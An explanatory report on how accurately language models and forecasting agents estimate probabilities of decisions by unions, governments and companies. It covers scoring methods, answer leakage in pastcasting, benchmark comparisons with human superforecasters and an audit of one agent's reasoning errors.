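# How reliable are language models' probability estimates about what people and organisations will do?

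## What makes a probability about someone's behaviour reliable?

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them how likely it is that a union will strike, a government will drop a policy or a company will cut jobs. The answer is usually a percentage.

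Weather forecasters have scored probability estimates since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed the score that most forecasting research still uses. Their methods also apply to strikes and elections, with some complications. Before anyone can score a forecast, though, somebody has to write down what would count as a yes. Forecasters call these rules the resolution criteria. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested models on whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had started a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days before the window opened, and suspended it on 22 October. No later strike followed, so the answer was no. If the question had simply been whether Nigerian lecturers would strike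 that autumn, the answer would have been yes.

### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a percentage. If the interface shows token probabilities, a researcher can instead ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its next token. A third method is to ask the same question many times and calculate the share of yes answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three methods, along with verbal hedges such as "probably".

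A model's stated probability can differ from the share of times it answers yes because the two measure different things. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of a strike every time it is asked, and answers yes whenever its estimate is above 50%. Asked twenty times, it will answer yes twenty times. That 100% reflects how consistently the model's estimate is above 50%, and is little guide to the chance of a strike. Asking for a percentage each time and averaging the answers avoids this problem, and also shows how much the estimate varies. Liptay and colleagues ran a forecasting agent (a model that searches for and reads sources before it gives a probability) based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 hard questions. On 38% of the questions, its eight forecasts fell on both sides of 50%.

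Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to write a word, which can differ from how likely it judges an event to be. If a model reasons in writing and concludes "so the union will back down", it will then put nearly all the probability on "No", however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and moved their token analysis to an appendix because of it. Reading a whole percentage from tokens is possible but fiddly. Where a model writes 23 as a "2" and then a "3", *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probability of the first digit by that of the second given the first. The interface it used returned only the five most likely tokens at each step, so the analysis excludes cases where the valid answers among them covered less than 90%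 of the probability.

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token confidence runs higher. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence. Michael and colleagues found that token confidence tended to be higher in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, which had reasoned in writing first. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) offer the best explanation of why such results conflict. They took the answers that five small open models had given on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text before each answer. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. This change alone reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. *How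 Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that ranks stated confidence as the less reliable signal, but Kim and Kang's result makes it hard to rely much on any general ranking. All of this work uses quiz-like questions with known answers, so it applies to forecasts only by analogy.

Most users can't choose between token probabilities and stated percentages, because a chat window shows only the stated percentage. Michael and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models. But stated percentages are coarse. When the same team asked models to predict lifespans, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from models that reason at length before answering. News that should move a forecast by two points may therefore not move it at all.

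### Scoring the number

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average this over many questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, and statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% lacks this property, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

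The average splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + base rate × (1 − base rate)

The base rate is the share of events in the set that happened. The other two terms require grouping the forecasts by the probability given. Calibration is the squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. Refinement is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way, and higher is better. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls these two terms reliability and resolution. The identity is exact when all forecasts in a group are the same number, but pooling neighbouring numbers into bins adds small leftover terms.

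In an invented example, three of ten companies go on to cut jobs. Forecaster A gives each company a 30% chance of cutting jobs. Forecaster B gives a 60% chance to five companies, including the three that cut jobs, and 10% to the other five.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (lower is better) | 0 | 0.005 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Base rate × (1 − base rate) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
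| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.125 |

A is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the firms did cut jobs, but it doesn't help anyone tell which firms to worry about. B's forecasts are much more useful for that, even though they are slightly miscalibrated because none of the firms in the 10% group cut jobs. The shares of firms that cut jobs in B's two groups, 60% and 0%, are each 30 points from the 30% base rate, which gives the refinement of 0.09.

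Liptay and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Of the four agents they compared, the one running Grok 4.20 had the best calibration but the worst Brier score. They compare this agent to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day without looking at a radar.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The observer's calibration is worse, because the front-runners were given 10% each and one in five became pope. But the observer's Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). So a claim that a model is "well calibrated" should never stand alone. Many papers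 base that claim on the expected calibration error. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) computes it by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the absolute gap between forecast and outcome in each. This statistic also ignores refinement, which is how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

The conclave also shows why Brier scores from different question sets can't be compared. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b, and always gives it as the forecast, has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for even-odds questions and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. A score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent on close elections but slightly worse than forecasting the base rate on rare resignations.

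Squared probabilities are awkward to read, and so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large public test called ForecastBench, now reports a rescaled version. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it like this:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster scores 100% for perfect foresight, 50% for always saying 50%, and 0% for being certain and wrong every time. Forecasters A and B would score about 54% and 65%. The score differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right: someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores 51%. Kučinskas and colleagues had to withdraw a claim that the index is strictly proper, because on a single question a forecaster does best by exaggerating their confidence to 0% or 100%. In their simulation,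 this distortion had almost vanished by ten independent questions. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score.

### Why one outcome settles so little

Events given a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so a single such event happening doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, though people tend to call it a miss. If a forecaster's 20% events never happened, the probabilities would be too high. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can fail on a single case. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 by how often events occur across a set, so that about sixty of a hundred events given 0.6 should occur.

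Even a hundred forecasts are too few for a precise test of calibration. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 60% a hundred times will usually see between 50 and 70 of the events happen, so the test can barely distinguish 60% from 65%. Political outcomes, however, are not independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 who assumes one candidate will win the US presidential election and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. This reckless method will top the leaderboard half the time.

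On Höltgen's account, a probability depends on which features of the case the forecaster chose to look at, so two forecasters can give different probabilities for the same firm and both be calibrated. In the example above, A gave 30% to a firm that cut jobs, while B, who had looked at more features, gave it 60%. Both were calibrated, because 30% of the firms A put at 30% cut jobs, as did 60% of the firms B put at 60%.

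Human behaviour differs from other subjects of forecasting because people have reasons to mislead the forecaster. Unions and governments make threats to avoid having to carry them out. The president of the Nigerian lecturers' union announced that the next phase of action would be "total", but at the same press conference the union said it would make the actual decision at a later meeting. In December it signed an agreement that included a 40% rise. The threat was evidence about the bargaining, but only weak evidence about a strike. People also change their minds, so the right probability depends on when the forecast is made, and estimates of 70% in October and 10% in December can both be right.

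Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can also change the outcome it predicts. A minister who reads that a strike is 80% likely may well improve the government's offer that evening. If the strike is then called off, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, although 80% may have been the right probability if nobody had read it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because we can't observe what would have happened without the forecast.

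### Live tests and pastcasting

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a model's probabilities are reliable, so researchers need large sets of questions, which they can run in two ways. One is a live test, in which models forecast events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench does this with questions that, according to Epoch AI, come partly from prediction markets and are partly generated from databases of conflicts, prices and economic statistics. The outcomes cannot leak to the models because they do not exist yet. However, researchers often have to wait months for the answers, and by then the models are out of date.

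Forecasts made at different times are also hard to compare. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters on the leaderboard (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) answered their questions in mid-2024, while newer models answer different ones. The leaderboard compares them by statistically adjusting for question difficulty. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but this point and its complaint about copying are both fair. A model can appear as accurate as the market by copying it, and GPT-4.5, with market forecasts in its prompt, submitted the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions.

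Pastcasting tests a model on questions that have already resolved, so researchers don't have to wait for the outcomes. The model should use only information from before each outcome, but this is hard to ensure. Paleka and colleagues list several ways in which later information leaks in.

Some test questions leak their answers through logic alone. Suppose researchers in 2025 test a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, that answer must be no. A model that knows the date of the test can deduce this without estimating how long she was likely to live. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way.

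Web search can leak answers into pastcasting, which tests a model on questions that have already been resolved. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages that predated each of 393 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions, at least one page returned contained the answer outright. One was a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017, and its owners had kept updating it through 2023. With clean pages, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 (lower is better), hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With strongly leaking pages, it scored 0.108. That second experiment used 93 questions chosen because a page had leaked the answer, so the gap illustrates a severe case and doesn't estimate the average effect. Still, readers should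 be wary of any pastcasting result that relies on an ordinary date filter.

Two studies use better designs. Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,100 web pages per question while the questions were still open, and their agents can search only those pages. Wang and colleagues combine an archive with live web pages. A second model screens the live pages by publication date without seeing the question or its answer, and it withheld 16% of the pages it checked.

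Screening the web pages does not remove what a model learned in training, which may include the outcome it is asked to predict. Developers publish training cutoff dates for their models, but Paleka and colleagues treat these dates as rough guides and advise a buffer of some months. Liptay and colleagues saw what looked like a leak of this kind when they gave their questions from October 2025 to Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026. Telling a model to ignore what it learned about later events does not solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

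Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would have forecast 40% for an event that happened, but a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%. The error falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the squared error from 0.36 to 0.09, so moving halfway removes three quarters of the squared error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive the general result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They also show that the usual check, comparing scores before and after the cutoff, cannot detect leakage. Four of five leading models failed it on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs. Models legitimately have more information about the months near their cutoff, and that alone produces the difference in scores that the check counts as leakage. Zhang and Stadie then used sounder methods, such as looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff,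 and found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged. Pastcasting is therefore usable if the questions postdate the training data and the sources really are frozen or screened.

### Accuracy, coherence and stability

Everything so far concerns accuracy, which needs outcomes. Two further tests do not.

A model's probability estimates are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. A strike by June cannot be more likely than a strike by December, and the chances that a bill passes and that it fails to pass must sum to 100%. If a model gives these two outcomes 55% and 60%, at least one estimate is wrong, and this can be known before the vote. Passing such a check proves much less, because coherent estimates can still be inaccurate.

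A probability estimate is stable if it stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Stability needs its own test because instability barely affects accuracy scores. If a model's estimates shifted ten percentage points up or down at random with the phrasing, its average Brier score would rise by only 0.01 (0.1 squared), which would be easy to miss on a leaderboard. But someone deciding whether to stockpile parts before a possible strike might see 45% with one phrasing and 65% with another, and act differently.

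For some questions, these two tests are the only ones available. Informed people disagree about whether a policy will have been good for a country in thirty years, and the outcome won't be known in time to score anyone's answer. Researchers can still check whether a model's estimates contradict each other or change when the question is rephrased.

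## How accurate are models on events that people and institutions decide?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on the short-term questions in the main tests. Most of these tests mix questions about human decisions with questions about prices, statistics and weather, and report one score for all of them. There is less evidence on decisions alone, and much of it comes from a company that sells forecasts.

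### Against skilled human forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a live tournament series called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions. The bots are programs that usually combine language models with web search. In early 2026, according to *FutureEval spring results*, the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other. The bots had only the last 90 minutes, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them to prevent copying. Metaculus formed the team from the ten bots that scored best on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, it used the median of their forecasts as the team's answer.

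On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
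| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 corresponds to the bots giving 49% to an outcome that the professionals put at 60%, and a score of −0.26 corresponds to the bots giving it 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The teams could still differ. The spring result had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so a test with 99 questions can easily miss a real difference of a few points in either direction.

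The near-tie also applies only to a selected team of bots. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, they scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Some FutureEval questions are about decisions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, but others are about petrol prices or how warm March was, and the team scores combine them all. The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete individually, seems to lean more towards politics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites questions about who would win Nepal's elections and whether the United States would attack Iran. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a system from the company Preseen came third. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots held five of the top ten places in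 the summer Cup by 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked highest. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and has several models forecast, and then another model weighs their reasoning. The p-value for its difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says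 the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

ForecastBench also scores its two kinds of question separately, which helps a little to isolate human decisions. In May 2026, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, which are generated from databases. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. But these are an imperfect substitute for questions about decisions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute's examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

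The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the ForecastBench data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment, which sells the work of superforecaster teams, reasonably objects that they worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better, and that they barely updated their forecasts. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Until its results are available, a model that reaches parity on ForecastBench has matched the forecasts those 39 people made on one day in 2024.

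ForecastBench's published scores are easy to misread because they are rescaled by the average difficulty of its questions, which changes over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI entry by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the AI entry Cassi led them by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score fell because the average difficulty had risen, while their forecasts and their accuracy relative to the market had not changed. Comparing Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were still ahead.

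### Do high scores come from copying the market?

Each ForecastBench market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 often copied this price exactly, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

The best evidence on how much the price helps comes from ForecastBench's own baseline models, which answered the same questions with and without it. Dominus calculates that their median score on the 0–100 Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of the models' apparent skill, and their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse.

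Across the whole benchmark, 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price supplied in the question file. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, scoring 5.7 and 4.7 points above what the supplied price would have earned. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and on their 57 questions they had a Brier score of 0.083, against the market's 0.100 (lower is better).

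Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, since other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument is fair for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled out its system for doing well on much of the same data.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much adding a model's forecast improves a prediction based on the market price alone. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, models improved the log-likelihood by about 0.001, with no upward trend from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 in the one round with human data. The results mainly concern models that received a prompt rather than systems built to do research. Research systems from outside developers did slightly better,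 though the paper calls that signal fragile. Vaticinus itself develops forecasting systems.

These findings show that many ForecastBench entries depend on the market price, but not that an AI system needs it. The strongest evidence that it doesn't comes from FABench, a test by Wang and colleagues that blocks known prediction-market sites. On its 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, six agents scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. Without search, every model scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market. The agents apparently reached market-level accuracy by reading much of the same public information as the traders. However, the sample is small, and the agents could still have seen the odds quoted in news articles.

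On some decisions, AI agents forecast largely by reading market odds. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the system did as well as the market, and according to its written reasoning for April 2026, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. A week before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's was below 90%. The Fed cut rates. One correct forecast is little evidence of who forecasts better, but this one shows how an agent that relies on the market can also adopt its uncertainty.

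The market price can also be beaten. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the election for 16 races, and gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101 for Polymarket. The scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but superforecasters were ahead either way. They had given Democrats higher chances than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. Since the same national swing could have decided those four races, the comparison is much weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be. It included no AI system.

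For someone asking about a strike or a court ruling, the main problem with a model copying market prices is that its accuracy score becomes hard to interpret. If a liquid market exists, they can read the price directly. A model is most useful where there is no market, and a score that depends on having a price is weak evidence of how accurate the model will be there.

### A test made mostly of decisions

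Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) is the closest thing to a direct test of forecasts about institutions. Liptay and colleagues built it at FutureSearch, a company that sells access to its own AI forecaster. Its 1,417 questions date from October 2025 and had resolved by the end of December. About 23% concern regulation and policy, 13% the US government, 12% the economy and markets, 11% security and diplomacy, and 10% court cases and investigations. The rest include elections and climate negotiations, but also extreme weather and space launches.

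Each agent received the question, its resolution criteria and a request for the most accurate forecast it could make, with no advice on forecasting. This setup approximates what a subscriber to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would get. The agents searched the saved web pages themselves, usually making 10 to 20 tool calls over five or six minutes.

| Agent | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
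|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Opus 4.6's lead over each of the others is statistically significant. Technical failures meant that Grok answered only 1,300 of the questions.

Comparing these scores with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, overstates how good they are. The three columns imply that about 27% of the events happened, and a forecaster who knew only that rate and always answered 27% would have scored about 0.20. Opus 4.6's error was roughly a third lower than that, and Grok's was less than a fifth lower. The agents' estimates therefore clearly reflected some information about individual cases, but most of the uncertainty remained.

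Grok had the best calibration but ranked last because of its refinement. Compared with Opus, its calibration was better by 0.002, but its refinement was worse by 0.034. The square root of refinement gives a typical distance between the base rate and the share of events that happened in each group of forecasts. This distance was 27 percentage points for Opus and 20 for Grok, so Grok was less able to tell which bills would pass or which talks would succeed. Forecasts near the base rate are easier to calibrate, because a forecaster who seldom says 5% or 90% has few chances to be badly wrong about how often such events happen. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a particular ruling would still do better with Opus.

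Liptay and colleagues report no human scores on these questions, so we can't tell from BTF-2 whether the agents match skilled forecasters on institutional decisions. BTF-2 also covers only one quarter, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. A forecaster that FutureSearch built by combining several techniques scored 0.119 on most of the same questions, so there was clearly room to improve even then.

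FutureSearch has since published results for newer models on a successor, BTF-3, which it ran between June and August 2026. BTF-3 has 2,386 questions, all asked as of late April or May 2026. The table gives scores on the 2,015 yes-or-no questions.

| Agent | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own combined forecaster | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 |
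| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.136 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium effort) | 0.139 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.139 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.146 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.147 |

The ranking doesn't reliably show which developer's models are best, because the Claude models and Muse Spark ran at a very high effort setting, while GPT-6 Astra ran at a low one. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, which compares nine agents on 1,430 shared questions, also can't distinguish the four agents ranked after Opus 5, whose Brier scores are within 0.004 of each other. Comparing these scores with those from BTF-2 wouldn't measure progress, because the questions differ.

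Another caveat to Opus 5's lead is that its training data run to May 2026 and so overlap with the dates of the questions. FutureSearch looked for leaked answers and found none. The model got none of five test questions about events in May 2026 right, including one about the winner of Eurovision. Its advantage was also smaller on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff than on those that resolved six weeks later. Most of its largest wins over other models were correct forecasts that something would not happen by a deadline. FutureSearch acknowledges, however, that more recent knowledge of the news could still have helped the model search.

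FutureSearch also benefits from a ranking that puts its own forecaster first, and it can use the ranking's questions to tune that forecaster. Its bot's second place out of 284 in the summer 2026 FutureEval bot tournament is somewhat reassuring, because Metaculus set and scored the questions.

### Where 50% would have done better

Recent models look less accurate on FABench. Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from politics and company earnings to films and weather. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4 on the Brier Index, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.173. On 76 questions, about a quarter, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, both with and without search. On 28 of those, no model beat the 50% forecast.

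The count of 76 does not by itself show bad judgment, because sound but uncertain forecasts would produce roughly the same number. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts 75% on one side of every question. The other side will win a quarter of the time, and on those questions the forecaster will score worse than if they had said 50%. Their overall Brier score would be about 0.19, not far from what the best agents achieved.

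The agents' research records are better evidence of that. In one case, several models trusted a launch window reported on social media over a newer official statement. In another, they applied an authoritative fact about one coin's production to a different coin. In a third, nearly every published forecast overestimated a film's opening, and the agents found that consensus and repeated it. Search moved the models' average from worse than 50% to better on 41 of the 287 questions, and misled them on 11.

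Search helped with questions about technology and health, where a company or regulator has often announced what it intends to do. On geopolitics, it brought little or no gain on average, and the agent running Kimi K3 scored 4.8 points lower with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the available coverage of geopolitics is largely commentary and competing predictions. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, search may help little with many questions about what governments will do, because they have the same kind of coverage. However, FABench doesn't score human decisions as a group, and its scores for single subjects can be based on as few as 13 questions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined to answer some political questions, so their scores leave out some of the most relevant ones.

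Without search, every model in FABench scored between 50.3 and 55.0, consistent with the 51.5 that ForecastBench's baseline models scored without a market price. Models working from memory alone therefore do only slightly better than always answering 50%, which matters for anyone using an ordinary chat window. Access to search helps less when a model hardly uses it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate from memory, but it read less than one page per question on average and gained only 2.4 points from search. Kimi K3, which read more pages than most models, gained 5.8.

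### If one side acts, what will the other do?

People making decisions often need a conditional forecast. A minister may want to know how likely a union is to call off a strike if the government offers a 10% pay rise, and how likely if it offers nothing. The tests above give no accuracy figures for such questions. Liptay and colleagues leave them to future work and expect them to be significantly harder. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) says FutureSearch's next question sets will include more of them.

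A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If the government never offers 10%, for example, nobody learns whether the forecast for that case was right. If one condition in ten comes true, a set of 1,000 questions yields only 100 scores.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing what to do. Suppose governments make large offers mainly when a union is determined to strike. Strikes might then be common after large offers, and a good forecaster would give them a high probability, even though the offers themselves make strikes less likely. A minister deciding whether to make a large offer needs to know how it would change the chance of a strike, and a record of accurate conditional forecasts would not show that a forecaster can estimate this.

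Ordinary forecasts imply some conditional ones, which can be checked for plausibility. FutureSearch gives an invented example in which an agent puts the chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance that it invades Austria at 7%. These numbers don't break any rule of probability, but together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 88% chance that it will invade Austria, which is absurd. FutureSearch had a model look for such inconsistencies in the BTF-3 forecasts and adjust the numbers to remove them. Forecasts from Claude Opus 5 needed an average change of 0.96 percentage points per question, and those from Claude Sonnet 5 needed 2.04. Across nine agents, those whose forecasts needed less adjustment were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is indirect evidence that better forecasters also judge more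 sensibly how events depend on each other. However, the check relies on a model's judgement of what is plausible and doesn't test any conditional forecast against an outcome.

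## Where do models misjudge leaders and organisations?

The most detailed evidence comes from BTF-2, the test built on questions from late 2025. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by the best single agent on the test, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and found serious reasoning errors in 24. In several of the published cases, the agent found the key fact but gave it too little weight.

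### How the audit worked

Liptay and colleagues drew the 130 questions from the roughly 5% on which the agent's forecast was furthest from the outcome and the roughly 5% on which it did worst relative to FutureSearch's own, more accurate forecaster. The experts looked for mistakes that a skilled human forecaster would be unlikely to make. Liptay and colleagues also ran the agent a second time and kept only the cases where both runs made the same mistake, to exclude one-off slips.

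The comparison with the better forecaster was meant to limit hindsight bias. Someone who knows that a strike never happened can easily find signs that it was never coming. The better forecaster saw only information from before the outcome, so if it put the chance of a strike at 30% where the Opus agent put it at 72%, a forecaster could probably have found reasons to doubt the strike in time.

This protection is incomplete. The first list depends on outcomes alone, and choosing questions where one forecaster beat another selects partly for luck. If the true chance of the strike was 51%, forecasts of 72% and 30% were equally far off, but one was bound to look much better afterwards. Nobody reviewed the questions on which the Opus agent did much better. The main reason to trust the better forecaster is that it was more accurate than the agent across BTF-2 as a whole.

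The experts thought most of the 130 forecasts were of high quality, which is unsurprising because a good forecaster's worst scores come largely from unlikely events that happened. The 24 serious errors are 18% of the forecasts reviewed and under 2% of all 1,417, but the experts didn't review the other 1,287, which probably contain more. Liptay and colleagues don't report how many errors of each type there were, how many experts took part or how often they agreed.

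### Taking a statement as a commitment

The fullest example is a question about whether the Nigerian university lecturers' union would declare a new strike by the end of December 2025. Its warning strike had begun too early to count. The Opus agent put the probability of a new strike at 72%, and at 75% on its second run. The better forecaster put it at 30%, and no such strike took place.

Midway through its research, the agent wrongly concluded that the warning strike had already settled the question, then noticed the start date and corrected itself. Its final reasoning relied heavily on the union's announced sequence of an ultimatum, a warning strike and then an indefinite strike, and on the union president's threat of "total" action. It left out that the union would decide at a later meeting, which the agent had noted during its research.

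The two forecasters also treated other evidence differently:

| Evidence | Opus agent | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in talks on five of the union's seven demands | Mentioned it, but expected no full settlement within weeks | Took it as a sign that the dispute was easing |
| A four-week ultimatum to the government from the Nigeria Labour Congress | Took it as pressure for a strike | Took it as a way for the union to wait without losing face |
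| The union's habit of giving the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike | Did not consider it | Counted it against a strike |
| The universities' Christmas closure | Did not consider it | Counted it against a strike |

The agent's doubts about a full settlement were reasonable but mostly irrelevant, because the union only had to hold off until January for the answer to be no. The agent's latest news was from 21 October, the day before the union suspended the warning strike.

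Liptay and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook bargaining rhetoric for a commitment, which is fair but only part of the explanation. The agent also relied on the union's record, in which indefinite strikes had usually followed recent warning strikes, and one in 2022 had lasted about eight months. A forecaster who ignored the president's words might still have put the chance above 50%. The agent's clearer mistake was to treat a decision as made when the union had openly postponed it.

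FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes two cases in which a forecasting agent's estimate was too low because it relied on a statement. In one, Donald Trump ordered an envoy on 6 October 2025 to halt all contact with Venezuela. The agent put the chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year at 10%. It mentioned Trump's history of abrupt reversals but treated the order as settled policy. Trump phoned Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, on 21 November, and both later confirmed the call.

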